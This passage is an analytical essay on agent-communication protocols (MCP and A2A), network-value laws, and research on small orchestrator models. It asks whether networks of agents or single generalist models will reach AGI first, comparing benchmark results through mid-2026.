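3. The supplier's agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own identifier. It can pause the task to ask for more information or authorization. If there are no tomatoes left, it might suggest a substitute and wait for a reply.
4. The restaurant's agent follows the task by checking on it from time to time, keeping a connection open for updates, or leaving an address for notifications.
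5. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it succeeds, the supplier's agent returns the result, such as a price and delivery time.

A2A's designers assume that the remote agent is opaque, so its tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden from the agent that calls it (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). That is the main difference from MCP, in which the host chooses each operation itself. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this opacity among the standard's guiding principles. A network built this way could therefore contain narrow specialists, different generalists or many copies of one model, and its members might not know which.

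### Who governs the protocols

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and Google launched A2A in April 2025. Neither company now owns its protocol. A2A moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025 and absorbed a competing protocol from IBM that August. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, with MCP among its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A joined MCP there on August 17, 2026.

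The foundation had 247 member organizations that month, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) names Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its main backers. Competitors have less reason to fear a standard that no single rival controls. Such a standard matters most for spontaneous networks, since a company that designs a whole network can connect its agents however it likes.

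### From cheap connections to network effects

If 50 agents each need to use 200 tools, developers would have to write 50 × 200 = 10,000 connections without a shared protocol. With one, each agent and each tool needs a single adapter, for a total of 250, and adding another tool takes one more adapter instead of 50 more connections. Connecting every pair of the 50 agents would take 1,225 custom links, or 50 adapters with a shared protocol.

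The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes engineers in finance and supply chains who had to write the connection again for every new supplier. The figure of 10,000 exaggerates the saving, since most agents will never need most tools. An adapter also doesn't give anyone permission to use what it connects to. Model Context Protocol's July release announcement (2026) reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

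Bob Metcalfe (2006), in *Metcalfe’s Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, shows how lower costs could lead to network effects. Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, holds that a network's value grows with the square of its size. If C is the cost of connecting each member, A is the value of each possible link and N is the number of members, the network breaks even when

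$$CN = AN^2, \quad \text{so} \quad N = \frac{C}{A}$$

If connecting an agent costs $5,000 and each possible link is worth $5, the network needs 1,000 agents to break even. A standard that cuts the cost to $500 lowers that number to 100. Tomašev and colleagues similarly expect the network to stay sparse while agents are expensive to deploy, and to grow suddenly if standards bring integration costs close to zero.

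How much value a network gains as it grows depends on what one counts. Metcalfe's law bases value on the number of links between pairs of members. Each of n members can contact n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1) links, or about n². *That Sneaky Exponential* (Reed, 1999) instead counts the groups that members could form. There are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of at least two members, so the value of a network that makes it easy to form groups should grow roughly as 2ⁿ.

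Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued in 2006 that both laws greatly overestimate a network's value because they treat all links as equally valuable. If a member's second most useful contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, then the total value of that member's contacts is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only as fast as log n. The value of the whole network, with n members, therefore grows as n log n. The table uses natural logarithms.

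| Rule | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odlyzko and Tilly: n log n | 23 | 6,908 | 300 times |
| Metcalfe: n² | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 times |
| Reed: 2ⁿ | 1,024 | About 10³⁰¹ | About 10²⁹⁸ times |

Under all three rules, making the network 100 times larger makes it more than 100 times as valuable. But 10³⁰¹ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so Reed's law can't describe groups that anyone actually forms. Reed concedes that the money and attention people can give a network won't grow faster than its membership, because each member has only so much of both.

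Metcalfe admitted in 2006 that he had never tested his law with numbers, and that the value of a link might fall in a large network, as it does for people who get too much email. *Metcalfe's Law*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, argues that later data on the value of companies such as Facebook and Tencent fit n² fairly well. Even if they do, Facebook's rise in value as people joined doesn't show that its users could together solve problems that had been too hard for a smaller group.

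### From value to capability

The argument is weakest where it moves from a network's value to its capability. Metcalfe's and Reed's laws count possible connections, most of which may add nothing to what the network can do. A thousand identical translation agents have about a million links among them but can still only translate.

Reed's count is much smaller when applied to skills instead of agents. If 1,000 agents have only eight different skills between them, there are 2⁸ − 8 − 1 = 247 ways to combine two or more skills. Another 1,000 agents with the same skills might be cheaper or less busy, but the number of combinations would still be 247.

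Reed partly answers this by arguing that a connection can be valuable even if nobody uses it. People buy phones that can only call emergency services, and most hope never to use them. The argument suits the case for AGI quite well, because a general system has to handle unusual tasks. An agent that knows maritime law may matter even if other agents consult it only once a year. But it adds to the network's range only if existing agents can't do the same work.

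Connections also have to be reliable, because failures accumulate over handoffs as they do over the steps of a long task. If each handoff is 95% reliable, a chain of ten succeeds only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 99.5% reliability per handoff. Checks and retries can help a great deal, but the protocols mainly ensure that a message arrives in a form the other agent can read, without ensuring that the summary in it is accurate or complete.

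An agent has to find a suitable partner before it can work with one. A2A standardizes the agent card, but Jones and Blount explain that the protocol has no single worldwide registry. An agent that knows a supplier's web address can find the supplier's card, but an agent that needs an expert in maritime law first has to find out who offers one. The Agentic AI Foundation lists several projects that are still exploring how agents could find and evaluate one another.

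Even a detailed card is weak evidence of an agent's quality, because the agent's owner writes it. Ghumare says the examples of an agent's skills are closer to product copy than to documentation. A cryptographic signature can show that nobody has altered the card, but not that the agent is good. MCP has a similar problem. Its specification requires applications not to trust a tool's description of its behaviour unless they trust the server, and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. These precautions are sensible with unfamiliar agents and tools, but they make it harder for a network to add new ones automatically.

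Paying a stranger requires more protocols. In the restaurant example, one protocol structures the checkout and another carries proof that the restaurant authorized the purchase. That proof may settle whether an order was genuine, but it would be less useful for deciding who should pay for the damage if the supplier's agent recommended an unsafe substitute. A company with a lot to lose might prefer a few known partners, even if it could contact many agents.

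### What people use the protocols for

MCP is very widely used. Its developers reported in July 2026 that its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* cites an estimate by PulseMCP, a server directory, of 67 million local server downloads in April 2026. A local server runs on the user's machine, so downloading one doesn't mean that two companies' systems exchanged anything. Download counts also don't show how many published servers people keep using.

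Data on actual calls are more informative. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Some of this growth probably came from OpenAI making more connections available, and the ratio doesn't show how many calls there were. Resend, an email service, passed a million calls in a month. Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, told MCP's developers that agents now make nearly 20% of its interactive queries each month.

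These figures suggest that agents use outside services heavily, but they are not evidence of collective intelligence. In the foundation's example, a user asks ChatGPT to prepare for a meeting, and it checks the calendar, finds Slack messages and emails, and reads documents from Google Drive. ChatGPT does all the reasoning, and the servers supply the information. Tunguz's *MCP Usage Shows Clear Infrastructure Focus* analysed 200 MCP tools about ten months after the protocol's launch and found that 54% of sessions involved infrastructure for software development, such as terminals and code generation. Tunguz is a technology investor and his sample is small, but the result is consistent with developers mostly using MCP to give a coding agent better tools.

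A2A is closer to what the collective-first claim requires, because it connects agents to other agents. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations supported it by April 2026, but an organization can support a standard without sending work through it. The most concrete deployments are on phones. Huawei uses A2A to let Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, pass long tasks to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that users can ask the assistant to start a message or a call.

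The WeChat connection lets agents from different companies give each other work. But the companies know each other and agreed on the connection beforehand, and an assistant that asks WeChat to start a call is using it much like a tool. Shopping comes closer to dealing with strangers. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A so that a customer's agent can deal with a merchant's agent from product search to delivery. The customer's agent is buying goods, though, while a patchwork AGI would have to hire unfamiliar agents for their reasoning, which requires judging whether the reasoning is good. The deployments the foundation names don't demonstrate this on any large scale.

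### One generalist can use every connection

Standards also help a single generalist, which is the strongest objection to treating them as evidence for the collective-first claim. An agent with one MCP adapter can use all 200 tools in the earlier example. It can also use A2A to consult another agent when that helps.

MCP's design suits a single agent particularly well. The servers connect to the host and not to one another, so a host with 200 tools has 200 links, whereas 200 agents in direct contact would form 19,900 pairs. The host can still combine any two tools by calling one and passing its result to the other. The extra links might save time or avoid overloading the host, but they wouldn't make many new tasks possible.

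Standards also make agents easier to replace. Axios reports that common protocols could help companies choose providers by cost, performance or speed instead of keeping whichever one they connected first. This makes it easier to assemble a patchwork of agents from several companies. If a much better general model appeared, companies could also substitute it for several of those agents without rebuilding the connections.

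### Private data and permissions

Defenders of the collective-first claim can reply that a single model, however capable, can't use a connection without permission. A supplier won't show customers the lowest price it would accept. Banks and insurers keep some of their data on mainframes that outside systems can't reach. Under A2A, an agent can reason over private information and return only its conclusion, so other agents can benefit from data they never see.

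Suppose four hospitals each have three patients with a rare disease, and a dangerous drug reaction becomes apparent only among all twelve. No hospital will share its records, but an agent at each one could count the local cases and pass on the total, so that together the agents could find the pattern. A far more capable model that could read only one hospital's records would have just three cases, too few to reveal the reaction however well it reasoned.

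This is a good reason to expect networks to last, even after single models become very capable. It is a weaker reason to expect a network to reach AGI first, since people count as generally intelligent without such access. For most jobs, the relevant comparison is an employee with access to particular accounts. An assistant that connects to a user's calendar, messages, email and files already has much of the user's access.

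Permissions may also limit the network. A hospital that refuses to let an outside model read its records may also refuse to let its own agent answer questions about them, since an answer can reveal private information. The network has an advantage only where data owners will share conclusions but not the data.

The agents at the four hospitals could also all run on the same model. The group might still qualify as a patchwork AGI because its members have different affordances. But if the agents lack only permission, the model they share must already have the general competence, as the generalist-first claim predicts.

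## Whether the orchestrator must itself be generally intelligent

Protocols let agents pass work to one another, but something still has to decide what the work is and which agent should get it. This leads to an objection that applies to any network, however well connected:

1. A network can handle an unfamiliar task only if something splits the task and assigns the parts.
2. Splitting and assigning arbitrary unfamiliar tasks takes general competence.
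3. So either the orchestrator is generally competent, or the network can't handle arbitrary unfamiliar tasks.

The claim that AGI will first emerge from a network of specialized agents fails whether or not the orchestrator is generally competent, because a generally competent orchestrator is already a single-model AGI, and a network without one is not AGI.

The argument doesn't fully justify the step from "generally competent" to "AGI". An AGI has to do a wide range of tasks, but an orchestrator only has to divide and assign them, which may require different abilities. A wedding planner hires a cook, a florist and a band but might not be able to do any of their jobs. The two premises are also open to doubt, because some systems coordinate without a planner and researchers have trained small models to direct much larger ones.

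### Coordination without a planner

An auction can assign work without anyone comparing the workers. Suppose a client offers a job to several agents and pays only if the work succeeds. An agent that spends c dollars on an attempt and succeeds with probability p breaks even at a price of c/p. One that spends $36 and succeeds 90% of the time can bid as little as $40, while one that spends $30 and succeeds half the time needs $60. The more reliable agent can bid lower despite its higher costs, so the client can choose it without knowing anything about either agent's skills.

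The winner can divide the job in the same way. An agent that wins a contract to build a clinic's booking website may know that the site needs a privacy review, and auction that part to a legal agent. The legal agent may then buy a translation. Each agent divides only work that it understands, and no agent has the whole plan. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices coordinate whole economies like this. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the source use less of it.

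So the first premise is wrong if it means that one component has to do all the splitting. But the auction needs agents that can estimate their own chances. If the agent that succeeds half the time estimates that it always succeeds, it can bid $30 and win. A record of its failures would eventually reveal the error, but there is no such record for an unfamiliar task.

Somebody also has to state the task. Hayek's manufacturers already knew what they were making and could work out what to use in place of tin. But if someone asks a network why she is always tired, the request might belong with a medical agent, a sleep specialist or an employment lawyer, and describing it well enough to attract the right bids is already part of the diagnosis. The network can still count as general if a person states the original task, since employees also get their tasks from other people. If a person has to restate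 every subtask, however, that person is supplying the general competence.

Paying agents for success also requires a judge. In *OrchSLM*, Zhang and Yao (2026) measured how much accuracy a network can lose when choosing among its agents' answers. Seven small models independently answered the same questions several times each. A rule then chose an answer based on how often a model repeated it, how many other models agreed, and how accurate each model had been before. A market of strangers with reputations would have roughly this information. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, at least one answer was right for 78.5% of the questions, but the best rule chose a right answer for only 43.3%.

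GPQA is multiple choice, so some of those right answers were lucky guesses that no rule could be expected to pick out. The gap was only 6 points on competition mathematics, where guessing rarely works. But one model there was much stronger than the others, which makes choosing easier. Adding models kept raising the share of questions that at least one model got right, but the accuracy of the chosen answers usually peaked with three or four models. So a network can gain a skill but be unable to use it, because nothing in the network can tell good work from bad.

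Ordinary software can sometimes check whether the work is finished. In *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026), one model acts as both the manager and the workers, with a fresh context each time, and it has not been trained to manage. If its program fails a sample test, the system rejects the manager's claim that the job is finished. On 100 hard programming problems, the system raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, from 66.8% to 92.4%. The tests explain only part of such gains, because 27 of the problems had none that the system could run, and an earlier version without this check also helped several models. The check also can't be used for most contracts or diagnoses, because they don't come with tests that a computer can run.

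### Small models that learn to delegate

The evidence against the second premise comes from orchestrators that are much weaker than the models they direct. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was trained at NVIDIA from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights. The orchestrator had a menu of tools, some of which were other models, and up to 50 turns to finish each task. Another language model wrote the menu's description of each model's strengths and weaknesses after reviewing that model's work on ten sample tasks.

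During reinforcement learning, the orchestrator was rewarded only for successful attempts, and the reward could be larger if the attempt was cheap, fast or in line with the user's preferences about tools. The team also varied the available tools and their prices so that the orchestrator couldn't learn to call the same model every time.

On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the trained orchestrator scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and a code interpreter. Averaged over this test and one other, the orchestrator cost about 9 cents per question, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5. When GPT-5 orchestrated the same set of models, it scored only 21.2% because it kept delegating to the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 had no special training for the role, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it shows that a model that performs tasks well can still delegate them poorly.

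*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an even smaller coordinator, with 0.6 billion weights, on the principle that it "need not be as capable as the underlying agents". The coordinator reads the task and the work so far, and a small added layer converts its internal activations into ten scores, seven for the models it can call and three for the roles it can assign them. The system discards any text the coordinator writes. A thinker plans, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier checks the result. The process stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

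Fewer than 20,000 of TRINITY's parameters needed training, and the team used an evolutionary algorithm to train them. The algorithm made random variations of the current values, tested each variation on real tasks, averaged the best ones into a new starting point and repeated the process. TRINITY solved 86.2% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, while GPT-5, the best model in its pool, solved 83.8%.

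While TRINITY only picks a model and a role, the Conductor writes instructions. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on 960 problems to train this 7-billion-parameter model to write plans of up to five steps. Each step specifies a subtask in ordinary language, the model that should do it, and the earlier answers that model may read. A plan earned 0 if software couldn't parse it, 0.5 if it led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right one. The Conductor scored 83.9% on LiveCodeBench, one percentage point more than GPT-5, and 87.5% on the hardest set of GPQA questions, where the best of the models it directs scored 84.8%.

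The Japanese company Sakana AI developed TRINITY and the Conductor and built its commercial product, Fugu, on them. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the faster version picks one model for each input, and the larger version, Fugu Ultra, writes workflows of up to five steps. *Sakana Fugu*, the company's beta announcement of April 2026, compares Fugu Ultra with its components on three tests. Fugu Ultra beat the best of them by 0.7 points on GPQA (95.1 to 94.4), 0.8 on LiveCodeBench (93.2 to 92.4) and 0.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of work on real software (54.2 to 53.4). The GPQA set has 198 questions, so that lead amounts to one or two of them.

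By June the pool contained newer models, and Fugu Ultra beat the best of three leading components on seven of eleven tests, tied on one and trailed on three. Its lead on LiveCodeBench had grown to 4.7 points because the comparison scores had fallen, while its own score was still 93.2. Gemini 3.1, for example, had 90.3 in the April table and 88.5 in the June one, perhaps because the selection of problems differed. Fugu Ultra's 4.5-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence of a real gain, although Sakana AI took the other models' scores from their developers where it could, so the models may have been tested with different scaffolds.

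### Where the planning happens

All the orchestrators behind these results could call frontier generalist models, and may have left the hard planning to those models. If the orchestrators instead did the difficult task-splitting themselves, the results would refute the second premise.

| Orchestrator | Leading models it could call | Test | Network | Best member shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra | GPT-5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 37.1 | 35.1 |
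| TRINITY | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | LiveCodeBench | 86.2 | 83.8 |
| Conductor | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | LiveCodeBench | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| Fugu Ultra, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 69.2 |

ToolOrchestra's orchestrator could also call models that specialize in mathematics and coding, but it rarely did. On an average task it called GPT-5 1.6 times, GPT-5-mini 1.7 times, the general model Qwen3-32B 1.3 times, and the specialists 0.3 times in total. Before the special training, the 8-billion-weight model scored 4.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with only search and a code interpreter. Letting it call the other models raised this to 30.6%, and training raised it to 37.1%. About four fifths of the improvement came from being able to call better models.

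Su and colleagues also tested the orchestrator with a pool of models it had not seen in training, which did not include GPT-5. It adapted better than any other orchestrator they tried, but its score fell to 22.0%. Claude Opus 4.1, which was in that pool, had scored 19.8% alone with basic tools. With both pools, the orchestrator scored about two points higher than a strong member working alone.

TRINITY explicitly delegates planning to its thinker. The Conductor writes its own subtasks, but they can add little to the original problem. In one example, the problem is to count the subarrays of a list that contain every distinct value in the full list. The Conductor assigns one model to develop an efficient algorithm and another to implement it in Python. The first instruction mostly restates the problem, so the worker has to do the hard part.

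Orchestration may also partly replace reasoning that the workers could have done alone. On three tests outside its training, the Conductor beat the best single worker by an average of 9.6 points when all the workers had minimal time to reason, and by 4.3 points when they could reason fully.

The orchestrators seem able to select when to get a second opinion. On one task, Fugu Ultra assigned GPT-5.5 to build a server for software packages, then assigned Opus 4.8 to list everything that might be wrong with it. Opus found that the server was the wrong kind and that GPT-5.5's final check had reached a leftover process instead of the new one. GPT-5.5 then fixed the server. Fugu Ultra only had to recognize that a review would be useful at that point, without identifying the fault itself.

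This is a bigger problem for the specialist version of the collective-first claim than for the mixed-generalist version, in which the workers are supposed to be broadly capable. Those workers may even complement each other in planning. Nielsen and colleagues found that the Conductor did best on LiveCodeBench when Gemini and Claude made the high-level plan and GPT-5 wrote the final code, although GPT-5 was by far the strongest of the three at such problems. In *Sakana Fugu*, its June 2026 launch announcement, Sakana AI even puts Fugu Ultra level with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, two Anthropic models outside its pool. If that is right, weaker generalists together did about as well as stronger ones, at least until newer models came out.

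### When the workers are narrow

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a network closer to the specialist version. One sub-agent searched the web, one wrote and ran code, and one read files. The sub-agents couldn't communicate with one another, so the orchestrator had to do all the planning. The team used only Qwen3 models, varied the sizes of the orchestrator and the sub-agents, and tested the combinations on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require tools.

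| Sub-agent size | 8-billion orchestrator, no reasoning first | 8-billion orchestrator, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 billion | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32 billion | 13.3% | 23.6% |

Żywot and colleagues found that once the orchestrator could reason before acting, the size of the sub-agents hardly mattered. They conclude that such systems are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited".

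A larger orchestrator didn't clearly help either, so this result supports the second premise less than it seems to. When every component could reason, a 32-billion-weight orchestrator scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, depending on its sub-agents, while an 8-billion-weight one with sub-agents of its own size scored 24.8%. Letting the orchestrator reason helped more than making it larger. The sub-agents also added little. A single 8-billion-weight agent that reasoned and had all the tools scored 21.8%, only about two questions fewer than the network in which only the orchestrator reasoned. All these systems got most of the questions wrong, so the pattern may not hold for stronger models.

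The study is compatible with the results for TRINITY and the Conductor. A tiny orchestrator is enough if its workers can plan, but if they only carry out instructions, the orchestrator has to do the planning. A network of narrow specialists could do without a planning orchestrator only if the specialists divided unfamiliar work among themselves, as in the chain of auctions, and none of these experiments tested that.

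### Recognizing a task without being able to do it

A system can have broad competence without deep competence, a distinction missing from the objection. An orchestrator may need to recognize every kind of task without being able to do any of them. A triage nurse, for example, can send a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist without knowing how to treat heart disease.

Xu and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of breadth in TRINITY. A simple classifier applied to the small coordinator's internal activations could tell without error which of four sets of tasks a question came from: mathematics, programming, academic knowledge or general reasoning. But it is fairly easy to tell a programming problem from a history question, and real jobs are often less clearly labelled. An orchestrator that recognizes a divorce settlement as family law will send it to a legal agent, but it needs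 enough depth in tax to suspect that dividing a pension might create a tax bill, even though it doesn't need to calculate the bill.

Choosing a worker also seems easier than telling it what to do. When Nielsen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of the Conductor, it learned to select the same workers as the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger version still scored higher, which they attribute to its better instructions to the workers.

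Even so, these orchestrators need far less breadth than AGI requires. A model that scores 4.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with search and a code interpreter can, after training, direct a group that scores 37.1%. The objection therefore doesn't rule out a network becoming generally capable before its orchestrator does. But the orchestrators in all these studies began as language models trained on broad text, which is presumably why they can recognize so many kinds of task. They are small generalist models, so a network that relies on one includes a generalist even if all its workers are specialists.

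## Whether generalist models will absorb the network's functions first

Small orchestrators learned in training how to direct larger models, and a company could train its next general model to do the same. Other things that a network adds might go the same way. This process, absorption, is the main reason to expect a single model to reach AGI first. It usually goes like this:

1. A model fails at some kind of task, so a developer adds a part that makes up for the weakness, such as a special prompt, a set of rules or a second model.
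2. The combination succeeds more often, and the developer keeps records of the successful attempts.
3. The developer trains the next model on those records, or rewards it for getting the same results.
4. The next model can do the task without the added part, which the developer then removes.

Fugu's training shows how a network can produce material for the third step. Sakana AI ran every model in the pool several times on a large set of questions with known answers, recorded how often each model was right, and used these records to train the orchestrator to choose which model to call. With the same records, the developer of any model in the pool could find the questions that its model gets wrong and a rival's gets right, then train the next version on those questions.

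### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known source of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a wide margin. Many chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mostly on searching enormous numbers of positions. Sutton gives similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

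*From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and more efficient algorithms 3. A general training method benefits from this growth automatically, while a hand-written division of labour stays the same.

Some researchers at AI companies have drawn the same conclusion about scaffolds. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in a 2025 interview on the podcast *Latent Space* that engineers had put a lot of work into elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times, and that reasoning models then made much of this unnecessary. He expected today's scaffolds and routers to become unnecessary too. In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Hyung Won Chung, then also at OpenAI, advised researchers to add the structure that current computing power requires and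 remove it later, because it will hold back a stronger model.

Sutton's essay supports the generalist-first side less than people often assume, because it is about which approach wins eventually. He says that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but that progress then levels off. On this pattern, a hand-built network would often be ahead for a while, and the collective-first claim would be true if AI crossed the AGI threshold during that time.

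In the essay, Sutton also argues against hand-built structure, not against having many agents. He recommends two general methods, learning and search. A thousand copies of a model that try different approaches to a problem are conducting a search, and an orchestrator like Fugu learns how to organize its workers. The lesson therefore counts much more against networks in which people assign the roles than against networks of copies or networks that learn to organize themselves.

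### Specialists and scaffolds that general models overtook

Several early cases fit the absorption argument well.

| Task | With a specialist or scaffold | General model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports (ConvFinQA) | BloombergGPT, March 2023: 43% | GPT-4, March 2023: 76% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | Med-PaLM 2, May 2023: 86.5%; GPT-4 with Medprompt, November 2023: 90.2% | o1-preview, September 2024: 96% |
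| Short programs (HumanEval) | Codex, 2021: 28.8% | GPT-4, March 2023: 67% |

Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch on text that was about half financial. GPT-4 had come out about two weeks before Bloomberg announced its model, so the specialized model was behind on these questions from the start, but it stayed slightly ahead of GPT-4 at picking out the names of companies and people in financial documents.

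Google made Med-PaLM 2 by adapting a general model to medicine. Six months later, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft beat it using GPT-4 and a scaffold called Medprompt, without any medical training. Medprompt finds similar questions with worked answers, has the model write out its reasoning, and takes a vote over several attempts with the answer options reordered. OpenAI's o1-preview did better than both with an ordinary prompt, and giving it worked examples tended to lower its score. In well under two years, a scaffold had replaced the specialized model and a new model had made the scaffold unnecessary.

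OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason step by step, so it didn't need Medprompt. In 2022, users had to prompt models to do this. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that putting a few examples with written-out reasoning in the prompt raised the language model PaLM's score on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. OpenAI later rewarded o1 for reaching correct answers after reasoning at length, and now tells developers they don't need to ask its reasoning models to think step by step.

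Coding is a less clear case. Codex was a version of GPT-3 with further training on code, and OpenAI stopped offering it to most developers in the month it released GPT-4. But OpenAI later released separate coding models again. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by the non-profit evaluator METR, has entries for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The next OpenAI model METR measured was GPT-5.4, which has no Codex label. Judging by the names, OpenAI has separated coding from its main models and merged it back more than once. A specialist can therefore be ahead for a few months at a time, even if general models always catch up.

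In all these cases, developers could get suitable training data and a computer could check the answers, so the cases are limited evidence about functions where either condition is missing. Generalist models should absorb those functions more slowly. For instance, a model can't learn from records that a hospital won't release, and it is hard to reward a model for choosing a good research topic when nobody will know for years whether it was good.

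### Networks that kept a lead in 2026

In mid-2026 the leading general models still had different strengths. Sakana AI's June comparison included Fugu Ultra's three leading components on eleven tests. Of the three, Claude Opus 4.8 was best on three tests, Gemini 3.1 on another three and GPT-5.5 on four, and Opus and GPT-5.5 tied on the last. If general models were absorbing the network's functions quickly and completely, they would have the same strengths, and combining them would gain little.

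GPT-5.5 had the highest average of the three models across the eleven tests, at 70.5. Sending each test to the model that did best on it would have averaged 72.8, and Fugu Ultra averaged 74.4. More than half of the network's 3.9-point advantage over GPT-5.5 therefore comes from choosing the best model for each test. Averaging such different tests is crude, but it measures breadth better than any single test does.

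On some tests, the models have grown further apart. On SWE-Bench Pro, the test of real software work, the best and worst of the three models in Sakana AI's April table differed by 5 points, while the newer models in the June table differed by 15. Outsiders also can't merge rival companies' models directly, because Sakana AI notes that this requires access to the models' weights, which the leading companies keep secret. But a company can train its own model on the same skill without a rival's weights.

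Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports the best counterexample to absorption. Fugu Ultra, a network of models, gained up to 7.9 points when newer models were added to its pool. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5, a general model that had been ahead of it, on complex coding and reasoning, even though Fable 5 was not in the pool. Much of the gain presumably came from better general models, which shows how much the network depends on its members.

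The lead is much smaller in the one long research task for which Sakana AI gives detailed results. An agent had about 14 hours to run 123 experiments on a small language model's training program, to make the model better at predicting text. Fugu Ultra averaged 0.9774 bits per byte over three attempts (lower is better), compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. Results for the same system typically varied by more than that between attempts, so the difference could easily be chance.

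### A network that contains the best model

A network can always include the best available model, so it seems that no single model can reach general capability first. If the orchestrator can pass every task to that model unchanged and return the answers unchanged, the network can match the model's score. If another way of organizing the work scores better, the network can use that instead. Its best attainable score is therefore never lower than the model's, so it reaches any threshold no later.

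This is correct, but the collective-first claim needs more. If the network reaches AGI only by passing everything to one model, that model has reached AGI at the same moment. The claim requires the network to get there earlier than the model, rather than merely no later, and whether it does depends on what the other members add.

A network can also fall short of its best attainable score. The faster version of Fugu scored only 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro in Sakana AI's tests, although it could have sent every task to Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2. Different scaffolds may explain part of the gap, but Fugu Ultra used the same scaffold as the faster version and scored far higher.

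Finally, a network may not have access to the best model. Sakana AI left Fable 5 out of its pool at launch because the model was not publicly available. The US government had put export controls on it shortly after its release. *Claude Fable 5.2* records that Anthropic later announced it had restored access. Models that companies keep for internal use are out of reach for longer. A company can build a network around its own unreleased model, but a spontaneous network of strangers' agents has to wait for the model's release. A single model inside a company could therefore reach AGI before any outside network, though the company's own network would reach it no later than the model.

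### How long the lead lasts

Since a well-run network with access to the best model can't be later, the useful question is how much earlier it could be. Suppose the best single model improves by r points a year on some test, and a network always scores g points more than its best member. If the model has s points now and the threshold is θ, the model needs (θ − s)/r years and the network needs (θ − s − g)/r. The difference is the network's lead:

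$$\text{lead} = \frac{g}{r}$$

The network's lead over single models doesn't depend on where the threshold for AGI is set, so people who disagree about the threshold could still agree about the lead. A modest gain in capability from networking can put the network years ahead if single models improve slowly, but only briefly ahead if they improve fast.

Fugu Ultra scored 73.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, and its best component, Opus 4.8, scored 69.2, so g is 4.5 points. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, had scored 53.4. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* dates Opus 4.8 to May 28. Anthropic's models therefore gained 15.8 points in a little under four months, or about 51 points a year. At that rate, the lead should be 4.5/51 of a year, or roughly a month.

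The network never had a lead, because a single model with a higher score was released 13 days before it. Fable 5 scored 80.3 on the same test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and was released on June 9, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra on June 22, according to Lushbinary's *Fugu Ultra Benchmarks Explained*.

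| Date in 2026 | System | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | 53.4 |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 | 69.2 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | 80.3 |
| June 22 | Fugu Ultra | 73.7 |

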